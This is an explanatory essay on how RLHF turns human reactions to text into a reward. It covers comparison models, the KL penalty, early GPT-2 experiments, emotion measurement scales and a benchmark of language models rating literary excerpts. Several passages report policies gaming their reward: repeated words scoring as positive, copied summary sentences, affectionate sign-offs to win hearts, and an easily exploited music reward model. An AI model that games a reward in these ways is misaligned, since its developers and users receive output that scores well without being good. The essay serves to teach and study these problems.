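# Turning human reactions to text into a numerical reward

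## From a reader's reaction to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's reactions to text. The model is first trained to continue text as its training data would, which doesn't favour a moving paragraph over an equally likely dull one. In RLHF, people then read samples of text and record which they think are better. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards text that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers use RLHF when readers can recognise good text but nobody can write down a rule for it.

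Readers' reactions to each text are combined into one number, the *reward*, which the model is then trained to increase. This creates a measurement problem (what a score of 80 means, and whether one person's 80 equals another's) and a training problem (what happens to a model trained only to get a higher score).

### The steps and their assumptions

The process starts with what a reader feels, the *evoked emotion*, which can differ from the emotion that the text expresses. A eulogy, for example, can express grief and leave its reader calm. Scoring the evoked emotion requires assuming that it exists in some definite form. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the premises that RLHF takes over from older fields, and the first is that human preferences exist. They note that some behavioural economists doubt this and regard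 "preference" as a stand-in for habits, norms and duties. The emotion also has to come from the text. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a collection of 9,020 ratings by 81 adult readers of 39 Chinese-language literary excerpts, checks this with a baseline that predicts readers' responses from position alone, without access to the text. Responses that this baseline predicts well are not specific to the text.

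Next, the reader reports the feeling, for example in a questionnaire, or shows it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction as a sign of feeling. This is a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing on it. This step assumes that the outward sign tracks the feeling, but hearts track it loosely. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so a missing heart is hardly evidence of displeasure, and users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly.

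The reader's report then becomes a number, or something from which a number can be derived. A *rating* is a number that a person gives to one text on a fixed scale. A *comparison* is a person's choice of the better of two or more texts. A *rater* is anyone whose ratings or comparisons go into the data (much of the literature uses "labeller" or "annotator"). In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Both forms assume that reactions differ in amount along a single dimension, so that "more" and "less" make sense for any two texts. Lambert and colleagues trace that idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that everything in life could be weighed.

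Usually several raters score each text. *Normalisation* transforms their scores so that they can be treated as lying on one scale, and *aggregation* combines them into a single value per text. This assumes that ten points from one reader are comparable to ten points from another, and that the combined value represents the group. A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Three readers score three texts from 0 to 100 for how well each text affected them. P is a frank elegy, Q is a cheerful note and R is a plain notice.

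| | P (elegy) | Q (cheerful note) | R (notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader 2 | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Reader 3 | 49 | 55 | 52 |

It is unclear from the table which text should get the highest reward. P has the highest average score, at about 64 points against 52 for R and 41 for Q, but two of the three readers put Q first and P last. Reader 1's scores span 80 points and the other readers' only six, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether reader 1 felt far more than the others or merely uses more of the scale.

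Fine-tuning needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers add a *reward model*, which takes in a text and predicts the human verdict as a single number. It is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one value instead of the next word. Developers who use it assume that its predictions hold for texts no rater has read. Lambert and colleagues, surveying work up to 2023, reported that reward models agree with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between two texts at random.

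The last part is the *policy*, the language model being fine-tuned, treated as a probability distribution over the texts it could write. Training shifts probability towards texts with a high reward. This step assumes that a higher reward means a better text, even when the reward is higher than that of any text in the raters' data.

### From comparisons to rewards

With ratings, the reward model can learn the pooled score directly. Comparisons contain no score, so something has to connect choices with numbers. The standard connection in RLHF comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked on simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, because in some domains people found this easier than giving an absolute score. To get from picks to rewards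 the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two texts, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the reader has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A's reward is higher by 1, that chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

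The rewards have to be inferred from the raters' choices, so training adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen text has a much higher reward than the rejected one and grows as that gap shrinks or reverses.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. This means comparisons can't determine a zero point, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

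The reward also doesn't reflect how strongly a rater feels, except when strong feelings make choices more consistent. Suppose the three readers above compare only P with Q. Q wins two times out of three, so the best fit sets r(Q) − r(P) at ln 2, or about 0.69. Reader 1's gap of 80 points doesn't affect the result, and one person who chose Q in two of three comparisons would produce the same fit. Nobody separately decides how to pool the readers, because fitting a single reward to everyone's choices already pools them. Lambert and colleagues call the belief that this works a presumption, by which they mean a premise that practitioners adopt without stating it.

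Christiano and colleagues amended the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%. They did this because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious, whereas the unmodified formula predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap between the options widens.

### The training objective

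Once there is a reward model, the policy trains against it. The usual objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The prompt is x, and y is the text that the policy π writes in reply. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over everything the policy is likely to write. The second part is a penalty for moving away from ρ, the model from which fine-tuning started. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, we take texts that the policy writes, divide each text's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, and its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards.

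Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, apply this penalty by subtracting β · log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) from the reward of each text. A text that is ten times as probable under the policy π as under the original model ρ loses 2.3β. They use the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, since the predicted rewards may not be valid for text further away. In their own tasks, the penalty was also meant to keep passages coherent and on topic, because the raters judged only style. When they removed it in a test run, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the reward function scored as positive.

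### The first language-model case

Lambert and colleagues treat the same 2019 paper, by a team at OpenAI, as the initial work on RLHF for large language models, though other groups had already trained translation and dialogue systems on human judgements. The team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They first trained it further on a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it write 24 more. One task called for "positive and happy" continuations and the other for "vividly descriptive" ones.

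Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. An earlier version had asked them for ratings from 1 to 10. The team dropped this partly because people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale, and partly because even two good raters' scores often needed rescaling before they matched. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four options. The probability of picking a continuation is e to the power of its reward, divided by the sum of this value over all four.

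For each task, 5,000 such choices were enough. The reward model trained on them scored about two million continuations during the policy's training, or 400 for every human choice. The team adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10 for sentiment and 6 for description. A divergence of 10 means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable as under the starting model. This is less drastic than it sounds, because any particular run of 24 tokens is extremely improbable to begin with.

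Ziegler and colleagues evaluated the models on 1,024 new excerpts, using the majority choice of three raters for each. Raters preferred the sentiment model to the untuned one 88% of the time, and the descriptive model to the untuned one 86% of the time. They also preferred the sentiment model trained on human choices to one whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews as positive or negative, 77% of the time. The paper's introduction quotes 86% and 77% together, as if for one task, but its results table assigns the 86% to description, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) confirms this. Training on four times as many human choices brought no clear gain.

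The 77% is the more telling figure, since both models in that comparison had been tuned towards positive text and only the source of the reward differed. As the paper acknowledges, the judges for all the figures came from the same pool of people who had supplied the training choices, so a high score shows that the model fitted those people's judgments, not that they were judging the right thing. The raters also agreed little with each other. Two raters picked the same sentiment continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time. The instructions told raters to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, so they judged the emotion expressed in the text rather than their own feelings. The resulting reward favoured happy text, but nobody measured whether reading it made people happier.

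The effect of fitting a model to its raters is clearer in the team's other experiments, where it collected 60,000 choices per model for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of the news cases and 96% of the Reddit cases. The team did not share that preference. It suggests that raters wanted to work fast, and that copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

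In one training run, a programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to produce the text raters liked least while still writing fluent English. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

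OpenAI released the code, and an early outside trial went less well. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes trying to improve computer-written poetry and folk tunes with about 7,400 ratings, gathered between November 2019 and January 2020. Samples from the tuned model won 93 of 210 blind comparisons (44%). The author suspects there were too few ratings, and also found the reward model easy to exploit.

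From there the method spread to better summarisers, question-answering systems and, by 2022, general chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Most of that work relied on paid raters who followed written guidelines. For the Meta project, Han and colleagues instead used hearts from ordinary users. They trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight. When training optimised too strongly for that reward, the model started ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

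## Which reaction is being scored

A user who presses the heart on a chatbot's reply may mean that the reply was affectionate, that it made them happy, or that they were glad to have had the conversation. A rater's score of 80 is just as ambiguous unless the question behind it was precise. It can stand for any of four things:

- the emotion that the text expresses
- the emotion that it evokes
- how strongly the reader feels, whatever the feeling is
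- whether the reader is glad to have read the text

A good joke usually raises the last three together, so it hardly matters which one a rater has in mind. The table gives plausible reactions to four texts for which the choice matters.

| Text | Expressed emotion | Evoked emotion | Strength | Glad to have read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy that the reader values | Grief, despair | Sadness, pity | High | Yes |
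| Horror story | The characters' terror | Fear, excitement | High | Yes, if the reader wanted a fright |
| Condolence letter | Sorrow, affection | Comfort, renewed grief | Varies | Usually |
| Unwelcome but true medical news | Almost none | Fear | High | Often, but perhaps not that day |

If a developer rewarded text for how pleasant it makes the reader feel, all four texts would probably score lower than a mild joke, and the easiest way to raise the medical letter's score would be to make the illness sound less serious than it is. Rewarding strength of feeling would raise the scores of the tragedy and the horror story, but it would also favour a medical letter that frightens the patient more. Ziegler and colleagues' raters judged the emotion a text expresses when they picked "positive and happy" continuations. A reward based on that would not measure the medical letter's effect on its reader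 at all.

Writers of these texts usually want something closest to the reader being glad to have read them, but a reader's answer depends on when someone asks. A patient may resent a letter the evening it arrives and be grateful for it a month later, once treatment has started.

These four can be split further. *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) lists ten kinds of response to stories on social media. It separates feelings about what happens in a story, such as sympathy for a character, from feelings about how the author tells it, such as suspense or curiosity. Either kind of feeling could lead a reader to rate a tragedy highly.

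### Expressed and evoked emotion

Researchers studying emotion in text long gave each text one emotional label without specifying whose emotion it was. Buechel and Hahn (2022, first presented in 2017) built *EmoBank*, a large collection of sentences that labels the writer's emotion separately from the reader's. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a journalist reports that Italy has beaten France in the World Cup final. The journalist may feel nothing in particular, while the news delights Italian readers and dismays French ones. The emotion a text evokes therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

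EmoBank contains 10,062 English sentences from headlines, fiction, letters and other genres. Raters scored them from 1 to 5 on *valence* (how pleasant the feeling is), *arousal* (how activated the person is) and *dominance* (how much in control the person feels). Five raters per sentence estimated the writer's emotion in one task, and five estimated the reader's in another.

Buechel and Hahn measured agreement by correlating each rater's scores with the average scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 for the reader task and 0.61 for the writer task. However, raters' scores differed from the average by 0.39 points in the reader task and 0.34 in the writer task. Reader ratings were also more emotional, meaning further from the neutral midpoint, and for sentences rated equally emotional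 in both tasks, these differences were equal on average. Buechel and Hahn concluded that the reader's perspective gives better data.

Both tasks, however, recorded estimates of emotion rather than anyone's actual feelings. In the writer task, raters inferred the writer's emotion from the sentence. In the reader task, they estimated what an average reader would feel, because the researchers wanted an objective basis for excluding careless raters. People can agree about an average reader and still react differently themselves. The researchers also deleted ratings that gave the lowest score on all three scales, about 10% in each task, because these looked fraudulent. They accepted that this might remove a few honest ratings, which would have been for the bleakest sentences.

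Studies that ask writers what they felt find that readers often guess wrong. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) used posts from Vent, a social network where people label their own posts with an emotion. Its 84 readers picked the writer's exact label 11% of the time on average, and the right broad category 34%. The errors may also be systematic. According to *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022), earlier work by Kajiwara and colleagues found that readers tend to underestimate writers' emotions, especially anger and trust.

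One reason is that writers leave things out. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compared how writers and readers described the events behind the same social media posts. The readers' descriptions resembled one another more than they resembled the writer's. Readers also identified emotions more accurately when they had understood the event. Their F1 scores, which account for both wrong and missed labels, were at least 50% higher for the best-understood quarter of posts than for the worst-understood quarter.

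Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what the writer felt. This is a serious problem if the aim is to help people convey their own feelings accurately. It doesn't matter if the reward is meant to track evoked emotion, because the readers' reaction is then the target even when it rests on a misunderstanding. Some texts also contain several people's emotions. In a tragedy, for example, the villain may be triumphant in the same scene that leaves the hero in despair. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) assigns a separate emotion to each participant in an event, and its results suggest that a single label for the whole text is too simple.

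Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-E²*, did ask readers about their own feelings. Thirty-six raters each answered the question "How would you feel when reading this event?" for 3,111 texts from news, social media and accounts of everyday life. They chose from disgust, fear, anger, sadness, surprise, joy and neutral. The researchers then compared the most common choice for each text with the emotion the text expressed. The two differed only slightly for news. On social media, 82% of neutral texts and 59% of positive ones drew a negative reaction. Among accounts of everyday life, 43% of negative texts and 56% of neutral ones drew a positive reaction.

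These percentages call for some caution. The researchers had no ratings from the original authors, so they used a classifier to label the expressed emotion, and some of the gap may come from the classifier's mistakes. They also counted surprise as positive, although bad news can be surprising. They had used a language model to select the texts, partly for leaving their emotion implicit, which probably made them harder to classify. All 36 raters were university-educated and aged 18 to 25, and even their reactions differed, partly with personality, which is lost when only the most common reaction is used.

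### Describing the feeling

To score evoked emotion, a developer needs to give readers a way to describe it. Psychologists have proposed rating scales, emotion categories, and questions about how the reader judges the situation, and each records something the others leave out.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged emotions around a circle. One axis runs from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal, so an angle can describe any emotion. Happy, at 7.8°, is almost pure pleasure, while excited, at 48.6°, combines pleasure and arousal about equally. Russell placed 28 emotion words on the circle by having 36 students sort them into eight groups, such as distress and contentment. The students were judging what the words mean, not reporting their own feelings, but he also found support for the circle in 343 people's reports of how they currently felt.

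Afraid and angry are very close together on this circle because both are unpleasant and activated. Dominance helps to separate them, since an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Russell had found a dominance dimension in earlier work with Albert Mehrabian, but he later interpreted dimensions beyond pleasure and arousal as beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences rather than as part of the emotion itself.

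The Self-Assessment Manikin measures valence, arousal and dominance by showing people a row of cartoon figures for each scale and having them mark the figure that matches their feeling. Bradley and Lang (1994), in *Measuring emotion*, compared it with an older questionnaire, using people's reactions to a series of pictures. The manikin needs three judgements per picture, compared with 18 for the older questionnaire. This matters for reward data because raters may have to score hundreds of texts.

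*The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999), a review of evidence on self-rated mood, concluded that the circle doesn't fit the data closely and that its dimensions aren't fully independent. The names of scales can also mislead. *There is no happiness in positive affect* points out that a popular variant of the model rotates the axes by 45 degrees. "Positive affect" in that variant runs from excited to sluggish, so it mixes pleasantness with activation. Contentment lies at a right angle to this axis, so if a condolence letter left a reader calm and content, the reader would score only in the middle. Using this scale as the reward would therefore produce livelier letters, even if the developer wanted comforting ones.

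Other researchers prefer categories. Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions that he considered universal: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a review of systems that detect players' emotions, cites his scheme and Russell's as examples of the two main approaches in its field. Six categories are easy to use, and Yang and colleagues' raters used them, plus neutral. But none of the six fits nostalgia or awe very well.

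In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, Cowen and Keltner (2017) tested how many categories of emotion people's reports support. Their data came from 853 people who watched short videos from a set of 2,185. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, one group marked which of 34 emotions applied to each clip, and another rated clips from 1 to 9 on 14 scales, including valence and arousal. The reports supported 27 distinct kinds of emotion, and labels such as "amusement" described the reports better than valence and arousal did. The boundaries between emotions were fuzzy, with anxiety shading into fear, then horror, then disgust.

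*Nature of Emotion Categories*, a published comment by Barrett, Khan and colleagues (2018), suggests that studies should ask more directly about variation within an emotion category and similarity between categories. This matters because a reader frightened by a horror story and a reader frightened by a diagnosis would both tick "fear", but few people would seek out the second experience.

EmoBank gives an idea of how much each description loses. About 1,200 of its headlines also had ratings for Ekman's six emotions, which Buechel and Hahn tried to predict from valence, arousal and dominance. With both writer and reader scores as input, the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.78 for joy but only 0.17 for surprise. Agreement between people on surprise was also low, at 0.36, but that is still twice the correlation for the predictions. So most of what people agree on about surprise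 is missing from the three scales.

Appraisal theory explains emotions by how a person judges their situation. Yang and colleagues quote the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who argued that two people can agree on all the facts and still feel very different emotions because they differ about what the facts mean for them. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a breakup. Someone who thinks they caused it may feel guilt, someone who thinks it was unfair may feel anger, and someone leaving a toxic relationship may feel relief. In an appraisal questionnaire, people rate each such judgement, and one of the datasets in that study has 21 of these ratings per event.

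For the medical letter, such questions would be more informative than a single rating of fear. A letter that frightens a patient is still good if the patient now understands what is wrong and what to do next. However, these questions make the questionnaire longer, and the answers vary between people in ways that are hard to predict. The same study fine-tuned a model to predict the spread of people's appraisals. On everyday events, the model's error in the average rating was 0.67, compared with 1.28 for always guessing the most common answer, but its error in the variance was 0.84, barely better than 0.88. A reward model with this weakness would predict the typical reaction to a text but not how far readers' reactions differ.

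### Mixed feelings and sad art

A valence scale that runs from unpleasant to pleasant treats the two as opposites. A reader who finds a condolence letter both painful and comforting has to pick a number near the middle, as would a reader who felt nothing. Whether people can feel good and bad at once is an old dispute. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a review of emotion theory for soundscape research, describes the disagreement between models that treat positive and negative feelings as opposites and models that treat them as independent.

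Asking about each emotion separately avoids the problem only if nobody combines the answers afterwards. For one dataset used in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, people recalled a rejection and rated 16 emotions from 1 to 5. The researchers then subtracted the average of the 13 negative emotions from the average of the three positive ones. Someone who averages 4 on both sets gets a score of zero, and so does someone who averages 1 on both. The formula also gives each positive emotion more than four times the weight of each negative one, because there were fewer positive emotions.

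Making people choose one label also loses information. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* treats an emotion report as a decision between the available answers. A person who receives an unexpected gift may be both surprised and happy, so either word would be accurate. If the form allows only one, two people who feel the same may give different answers.

Mixed feelings are easy to see in reactions to art. Taruffi and Koelsch (2014), in *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, surveyed 772 people online about why they listen to sad music. Respondents reported nostalgia more often than any other emotion, including sadness. The rewards they described included empathy and the chance to feel sad without real-life consequences. Respondents were recalling their experiences with music, so the survey doesn't show how people feel from moment to moment or how they react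 to text. The results do suggest that a listener can recognise music as sad, feel something other than plain sadness and be glad of it, and that a single question about sadness would miss most of this.

In *PO-EMO*, Haider and colleagues (2020) annotated 3,650 lines of German poetry and 1,240 lines of English poetry with the emotions each line evokes in readers. They argue that the usual basic emotions don't suit art, so they used a set of aesthetic emotions instead. They also allowed more than one label per line to capture mixed feelings, so a line can be marked as both sad and beautiful. But the labels don't record how much of each feeling the reader had, or whether the sadness was part of what made the line beautiful.

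### Combining the scales

A developer who collects valence, arousal and dominance has to combine them into one reward. The obvious way is a weighted sum:

score = a · valence + b · arousal + c · dominance

The weights fix an exchange rate. If a is twice b, one extra point of valence is worth two points of arousal. With equal weights of one third, every point is worth the same, whichever scale it comes from. Consider two readers who rate their feelings from 1 to 9:

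| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Equal weights | Valence counts double | Arousal counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5.67 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Reader B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 6.25 |

Reader A is calm and happy. Reader B is agitated and unhappy but still fairly in control, which is close to anger. With equal weights, both reactions get the same score, so training a policy on that score would not favor comforting readers over angering them. Doubling one weight or the other determines which reaction scores higher.

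The ratings can't determine the weights, because they don't measure how much calm a reader would give up for more pleasure. One set of weights also probably couldn't work for every kind of text. A horror story should raise arousal and a letter about a diagnosis should probably keep it down, so the same weight would need to be positive for one and negative for the other. A rater who instead picks the better of two texts still applies their own weights, but the data contain only the choice. Developers can also keep several rewards separate for longer, but the policy still has to trade them off when it can't improve all of them at once.

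### Feelings that change during reading

A single score also omits when the reader had each reaction. Suppose a reader rates valence after each of seven parts of a story and gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The story gets worse and then ends happily. Another text is rated 5 throughout. The story has a lower average than the other text, 4.43 against 5, but a higher final rating, 8 against 5. A reward based on the average would discourage a policy from writing any plot in which things go badly for a while.

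People's memory of an experience also differs from the average of its moments. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds, then kept the hand in for another 30 while the water warmed slightly. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total. Findings like this led to the *peak-end rule*, which estimates how people remember an experience by averaging its most intense moment and its last one.

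The rule gives the story two possible scores, because its lowest rating (2) and highest rating (8) are equally far from 5, the neutral point of the nine-point scale. The story scores 8 if the happy ending counts as the peak, but 5, the same as the flat text, if the low point does. The cold-water experiment doesn't show which to use, because it involved a short, purely unpleasant experience with no meaning to work out. A story's ending can also change what the earlier parts meant. And the rule concerns how people remember an experience, so a developer who cares about how a patient feels while reading a letter would have no reason to use it.

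To find out which summary of readers' reactions fits best, researchers would need ratings made while people read and an overall verdict afterwards. Studies of emotion in other settings have collected both kinds of report. In the datasets used by *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, some people watched videos of themselves and rated their feelings every half second, while others reported how they felt before and after a conversation, and then how they had felt during it.

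For literature, the most detailed record of this kind is *LitArc-Bench*. Its readers, from two classes at a university in Beijing, rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9 after each of an excerpt's seven segments. They were instructed to report their first impressions without reading ahead or changing earlier answers. Each excerpt had 5 to 17 readers. Readers gave no overall verdict on an excerpt, so the data can show how their feelings changed but not which summary of those changes they would endorse.

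The readers agreed only moderately about this movement. For each excerpt, the researchers estimated the reliability of the panel's average, where 1 would mean that another panel of the same size should give the same ratings. They also correlated each reader's seven ratings with the other readers' average ratings. The table gives typical values.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
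| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| One reader against the rest of the group | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

For 11 of the 39 excerpts, the reliability estimate for arousal was below zero, which means that disagreement between readers outweighed any shared pattern. Some of this disagreement may come from individual readers using the scale inconsistently from one moment to the next. Still, the result suggests that readers often disagree about which parts of a text are exciting, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to reward exciting text. EmoBank's raters appear to agree more, with a correlation of 0.60 for arousal between each rater's scores and the average, but that average included the rater's own scores, and the raters were judging how an average reader would respond to unrelated sentences.

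The researchers then had three language models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) read the excerpts one segment at a time and give the same three ratings. They compared the readers' average ratings with those from the models, the position-only baseline and a list of words with known emotional ratings.

| Typical correlation with readers' averages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
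| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Position only | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Word list | 0.26 | 0.25 | – |

A segment's position alone predicts arousal surprisingly well, because excerpts tend to build up. Average arousal rose from 5.03 in the first segment to 5.71 in the sixth, so a model could score well just by predicting that arousal will rise. To rule this out, the researchers looked at places where readers' ratings moved at least half a point against the usual trend. The models got the direction right in 69 to 76% of these cases for valence, 61 to 68% for arousal and 53 to 67% for dominance. They were clearly following the text for valence, but the lowest figure for dominance is little better than chance.

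GPT-5.6-sol tracked the group's average more closely than a typical reader did, but this doesn't make it a better reader. Each person's ratings include individual reactions that the average smooths out. The results also come from one run per model on each excerpt, and the models' training data may have included some of the works.

The models were worse at getting the level right. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings averaged 0.71 points below the readers' for valence, 0.44 below for arousal and 0.69 below for dominance. A predictor that combined position with the word list had smaller errors for valence and arousal than any of the three models, even though it followed the ups and downs much less well. A reward based on differences between texts isn't affected if a model's ratings are too low by the same amount everywhere. The error matters when people rate some texts and a model rates the rest, because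 the texts rated by GPT-5.6-sol would score about 0.7 points too low on valence compared with the others.

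## Getting a number from one reader

The readers in *LitArc-Bench* rated valence from 1 to 9. A reader's rating rises by one point whether it goes from 4 to 5 in one segment or from 8 to 9 in another, but the feeling may not have changed by the same amount. This affects what a developer can do with the ratings, including whether it makes sense to average them.

### Ordinal and interval scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an *ordinal* scale, such as places in a race, only the order matters, so any change that keeps the order preserves the meaning. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps also stand for equal amounts. The only such changes are then multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

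Averaging ratings assumes an interval scale, on which equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in the reader's judgment. Suppose a reader uses a five-point scale and gives every text by model M a 3, while half of model N's texts get a 1 and the other half get a 4. M has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If we relabel 4 as 8 and 5 as 9, the scores keep their order, but N's average rises to 4.5 while M's stays at 3.

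| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 3 and 3, average 3 | 1 and 4, average 2.5 |
| Relabelled ratings | 3 and 3, average 3 | 1 and 8, average 4.5 |

Both versions put the texts in the same order, but M has the higher average in the first and N in the second. If the ratings are only ordinal, neither result is more correct. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the reader's step from 3 to 4 is five times as large as the step from 2 to 3.

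This problem affects training because the usual objective maximises the expected reward, which is an average. A policy trained on the original numbers would learn to write safe texts like M's, while one trained on the relabelled numbers would learn to take risks like N's.

Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data are often useful in practice. Sometimes the relabelling can't change which model has the higher average. If, at every point on the scale, one model has at least as large a share of its texts at or above that point as the other does, its average will be at least as high under any relabelling that keeps the order. M and N don't meet this condition, because M has more texts at 3 or above and N has more at 4 or above.

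Rewards fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model have equal intervals, because a gap of a given size always means the same chance that the reader prefers the higher-scoring text. But the gap measures how predictable the reader's choice is, not how strongly the reader feels, so a tiny improvement that a reader always notices would produce a very large gap.

### Five ways of asking

| Format | What the reader does | What it keeps | What it discards |
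|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | Picks one of a few labelled points, often five | A rough level for each text | Differences smaller than one step |
| Slider | Marks a position from 0 to 100 | A finely graded level | Little, though the fine detail may be noise |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two texts | Their order | Both levels and the size of the gap |
| Best of n | Picks the best of several texts | That the winner beats each of the others | The order of the rest, all levels and all gaps |
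| Graded preference | Picks the better text and says by how much | The order and a rough gap | Both levels |

Comparisons remove some of a rater's personal habits. Suppose that a reader's score for a text x is

s(x) = a + b · u(x)

where u(x) is how good the text seems to that reader. The *offset*, a, moves all of the reader's scores up or down relative to other raters'. The *slope*, b, sets how many points the score moves when the text changes by a given amount. Subtracting the scores for two texts gives

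s(A) − s(B) = b · [u(A) − u(B)]

so the offset cancels out. A plain choice keeps only the sign of this difference, which removes the slope as well. A harsh reader and a generous one who both like A better therefore give the same answer. A graded preference also removes the offset but brings back part of the slope, since one reader may say "much better" where another with the same feelings says "slightly better".

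A comparison shows which text a reader prefers, but not how good the reader finds either one. A reader picking the less dull of two dull texts gives the same answer as one picking between two deeply moving texts. If a patient prefers one of two letters about a diagnosis, the hospital still doesn't know whether either is fit to send.

A plain choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is, so reader 1's 80-point gap in the earlier example counted no more than another reader's 6-point gap.

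Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four texts. Each pick settles three of the six possible pairs, but the rater has to read all four texts. A choice between two carries at most one bit of information and a choice among four at most two, so both give at most half a bit per text read. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits per text, and a slider with 101 positions up to 6.7. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people making them more reliably than ratings.

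### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

Ratings and comparisons are hard to compare fairly when they come from datasets with different texts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both for the same chatbot replies. Raters saw a prompt with two replies and first rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better reply and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which the team recorded as a number from −3 to 3.

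Raters couldn't declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely for differences. They could mark both replies as invalid, and the team excluded those answers.

The pooled preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This probably overstates how well the formats agree, since raters gave both in one sitting and may have tried to make them match. Even so, when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of those preferences may have been based on qualities other than helpfulness, but the five-point scale was probably also too coarse to separate the replies.

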